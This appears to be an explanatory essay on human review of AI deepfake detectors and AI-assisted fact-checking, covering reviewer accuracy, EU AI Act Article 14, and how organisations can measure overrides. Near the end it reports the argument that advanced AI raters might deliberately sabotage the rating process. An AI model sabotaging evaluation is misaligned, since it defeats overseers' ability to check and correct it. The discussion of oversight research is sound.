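Whether a reviewer can recognise mistakes depends on the material and the person. Unaided people do little better than guess on most deepfakes, but they were far more accurate than the average detector on the home videos that Postiglione and colleagues collected. The reviewer's accuracy on the items that fool the detector matters most. People who saw ExaGPT's verdicts and evidence were only somewhat better than chance at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

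People who disagree with a wrong verdict usually stand by their own judgment. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose first answer was right kept it in 80% of cases when the AI wrongly contradicted them. This premise therefore has better support than warnings about automation bias might suggest, but there are serious exceptions. Experienced breast-screening readers caught far fewer of the cancers an AI had missed when they could see its results. Working reviewers may also lack the time to follow up a doubt. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, said that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

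The premise that reviewers leave correct verdicts alone has the least support. In the same ten datasets, people whose first answer was wrong kept it in 66% of cases when the AI correctly contradicted them. Leaving most correct verdicts alone is also not enough. If a detector is 95% accurate and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, the reviewer adds 2.5 correct answers per 100 items. Reversing about 2.6% of the 95 correct verdicts would cancel that gain. The table shows this threshold for other detectors.

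| Detector accuracy | Correct verdicts a reviewer can reverse before accuracy falls, if they correct half of the mistakes | The same, if they correct every mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists disagreed with about 18% of the correct suggestions. Reviewers who rejected a 90% accurate detector's correct answers at that rate would lower overall accuracy even if they corrected all of its mistakes.

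### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act writes parts of the backstop argument into law. Its Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a class that includes some used in education, hiring and credit scoring, and requires that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider that supplies a system must enable the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

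- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Many detectors of synthetic media probably fall outside the high-risk class, but one that police use to assess evidence, or that a university uses to catch cheating in exams, might be high-risk.

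These provisions address whether people can recognise a system's mistakes and act on them, but not the risk that people reject correct output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are prone to others, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust algorithmic advice. They found no explanation for this choice in the Act's drafting history.

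The omission could matter, because a warning about overreliance may make reviewers more sceptical of correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, as the sceptics were in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere with a system if doing so would increase risks or worsen its performance, but the final Article 14 has no such limit.

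Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong party. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. Although that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, Article 14 does not make it responsible for their awareness of the bias. The duty is also hard to enforce, because for many decisions it is difficult or impossible to establish what an unbiased reviewer should have concluded. Enforcement would be easier for synthetic media detection, because a regulator could test reviewers on items of known origin.

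Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences, according to a recital (an explanatory note in the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The recital also allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

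A second person helps only if they judge independently. Suppose each checker confirms 90% of correct matches and 30% of false ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 81% of the correct matches and only 9% of the false ones. If the second always agrees with the first, the rates stay at 90% and 30%. Both checkers know which match the software proposed, while people in the tie-breaking method never see the AI's answer. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

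Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including biometric identification and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

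### Green's critique and the replies to it

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, people seem unable to provide the oversight expected of them. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly. Second, the policies therefore promise a safeguard that doesn't work, which makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm they cause.

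European data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. EU guidance says the person's involvement must be meaningful, but an outsider may find it hard to tell whether it is.

Green instead proposes requiring institutions to justify their use of algorithms. Before the public reviewed its plan, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the task and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It would also track overrides once the system was in use.

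One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the concern that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems, but argues that the debate has neglected the question of when oversight is effective. Experimental evidence supports asking that question. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combining people with AI usually produced gains when the people were better at the task than the AI, so a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms would be too strong.

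This reply weakens Green's diagnosis more than the remedy. If oversight works in some settings and does harm in others, an agency has even more reason to test its own arrangement first. Laux and Ruschemeier propose a less demanding reform, in which technical standards for complying with the AI Act would refer to current research on automation bias and how people work with AI. That would help only if the standards also covered cases where people reject correct advice.

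### Reasons for human review other than average accuracy

A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having, but most of the reasons don't require a person to decide every item.

One such reason, which Berger and colleagues note, is that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be legally and ethically responsible for a decision. But the responsible person doesn't have to be the one who checks each item. A manager who chose the detector, set its cut-off and knew its error rates has more control over its mistakes than a reviewer who checks 300 clips a day and can't tell good fakes from genuine footage. The case for a human decision on every item is stronger when the outcome is a punishment, such as expelling a student, because a detector's score can't settle whether there is enough proof.

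A right of appeal needs a person only for disputed items, and people who appeal often bring evidence that the first reviewer lacked, such as drafts of an essay. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine items. Among 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, it makes 203 errors: 5 missed fakes and 198 false flags. If half of the people with flagged videos appeal, and the appeal panel is right 90% of the time, the panel will review about 147 cases. It will clear about 89 genuine videos and restore about 5 fakes, reducing the errors to about 119. Because appeals seldom reveal missed fakes, an organisation also needs to audit the items it passes.

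The best reason to have a person check each item is the risk of rare but catastrophic errors. In the earlier example with a 95% accurate detector, the reviewer corrected errors on 2.6% of items and introduced new ones on 21.3%. Review would reduce total harm only if the average corrected error would have been more than about eight times as harmful as the average new one. That could be true of large payments or of a video that appears to show a leader declaring war, but it is unlikely for most posts. The reviewer must also have a way to catch the error, such as phoning the supposed speaker. A bank can limit harmful overrides by letting reviewers delay a payment that the detector has passed, but not approve one that it has flagged.

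New generators can make a detector fail without warning. An organisation can discover this by regularly testing the detector on recent fakes, without having anyone review every item, but it still needs people who can take over when the detector fails. Berger and colleagues warn that review in which a person has the final say may erode people's skills as they come to rely on the AI, so judging some items without its verdict could be useful practice.

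Another reason for human review is legitimacy, because people may accept a decision more readily if a human has considered their case. An appeal to someone who can change the outcome can provide that legitimacy. But telling people that a human checks every decision falsely reassures them if the reviewer merely approves the software's output.

Article 14 seems to allow these alternatives. It requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, but requires them to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification.

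### People who check AI answers

AI developers face a similar problem when they pay people to rate their models' answers and use the ratings in training. If raters can't recognise a false answer, training may reward answers that are merely convincing. Researchers working on "amplified oversight" look for ways to use AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform the people supervising them.

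Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Human raters, who could search the web, decided whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI rater did the same task by searching for evidence, selecting quotations, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

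The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the average person on 75.1%. Each sentence had about five or six human ratings, and taking the majority vote raised human accuracy to 80.6%. The researchers used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
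| Majority of unassisted people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with unassisted people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 after seeing evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Routing worked because the AI was less confident when it was likely to be wrong, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on those sentences. When people rated every sentence, they were less accurate than the AI alone, even with AI assistance. The gain from routing to unassisted people was only 1.6 points, and may be slightly overstated because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

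They also tested nine kinds of assistance, each on a separate group of about 72 people. Only showing the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. Raters who saw this evidence were right 73.3% of the time. The paper gives 69.3% for raters without help, though its separate figures for sentences the AI got right and wrong imply about 67%.

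When the AI's hidden verdict was right, seeing the evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw the evidence were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the AI was right, or 84% if they saw its confidence too. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused overreliance, while showing the verdict alone had no clear harmful effect.

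In another version, raters saw two AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This debate didn't cause overreliance, but it also didn't help raters when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of assistance.

In a later round, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters from the same pool had become much better without help, averaging 82.7% on all the sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences. Routing sentences to these more practised raters without assistance produced 90.3% accuracy overall. The 91.3% in the table came from a round that was open to people who had already taken part, so practice may explain much of its advantage over the 89.3% that unassisted newcomers achieved.

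*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could negate the benefit of involving a person. The results support this concern. They also suggest that an organisation should retest a reviewer's tools as the reviewer improves.

### Where the comparison with synthetic media breaks down

In both fact-checking and deepfake detection, the machine is often more accurate than the person on average, and showing its verdict can lead people to accept its mistakes. But a rater who doubts a date in a Gemini answer can look it up, and a quotation from a reliable website can settle the question, while a reviewer who doubts a face often has only the face to examine. A heat map shows the reviewer where the detector found something suspicious, but it doesn't settle whether the face is fake.

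The closest equivalent to Jain and colleagues' evidence would be material from outside the file, such as earlier footage of the same place. Software could gather this material and show it to reviewers without giving a verdict. The fact-checking results give some reason to expect this to work for a video like Netanyahu's, but not for a stranger's profile picture that appears nowhere else.

Routing by confidence may also work poorly with video detectors. The AI fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, but the 95 detectors that Postiglione and colleagues tested on home videos were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

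Unlike whether a video is synthetic, whether an AI's answer suits people's values depends partly on what those people want. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about their own preferences. They also argue that advanced AI raters might deliberately sabotage the rating process, which is a reason to keep people involved even if the AI scores better in ordinary tests. A person could catch such sabotage only if they could check the answers, which will become harder as models take on work that few people understand.

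### What an organisation would have to measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that reviewers are trained and can override the detector, but an organisation needs data to find out whether their overrides do more good than harm.

An organisation that relies on a human as the last check should first measure the accuracy of the detector alone, the reviewers alone and the two together, on the same kind of material. It can measure the detector's accuracy from its original verdicts if the system saves them before anyone changes them. It can measure the reviewers' accuracy by hiding the detector's verdict on a random sample of items. The organisation should record detection and false-alarm rates separately, so that it can recalculate accuracy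 if fakes become more or less common.

It also needs to count helpful and harmful overrides, though small counts can mislead. If 12 of a team's 20 overrides are helpful and 8 are harmful, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. With 120 helpful and 80 harmful, the proportions are the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

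An organisation seldom learns from its everyday queue which overrides were right, so it should add test items of known origin, both synthetic and genuine. This is much more efficient than checking random items. If 1% of a queue is fake, 500 random items will contain about five fakes, too few to show whether the detector is failing. If the organisation instead adds 50 fakes from a new generator, a detector that still catches 95% will miss two or three, while one that catches only 60% will miss about 20.

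Some seeded items should be ones the detector gets wrong, to test whether reviewers can correct it. The results then need reweighting to match the detector's error rate in the real queue. Suppose the detector is wrong on 200 of 400 seeded items, and reviewers correct 40% of its mistakes but reverse 8% of its correct verdicts. Review raises accuracy on the seeded items from 50% to 66%. At the same rates, in a queue where the detector is 95% accurate, review would lower accuracy to 89.4%. Reviewers might learn to distrust the detector if they saw too many of its mistakes, so seeded items should be a small share of the queue and arrive over several weeks.

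Team averages can hide large differences between reviewers, so each reviewer needs an individual score that is updated regularly. One of the expert readers in the study by Russell and colleagues caught at least 87% of AI articles from earlier models but only 17% of those from o1-pro. An organisation with recent scores could give disputed items to its best reviewers and reassign those whose overrides do more harm than good, for example to tracing original recordings or phoning the people who appear in them.
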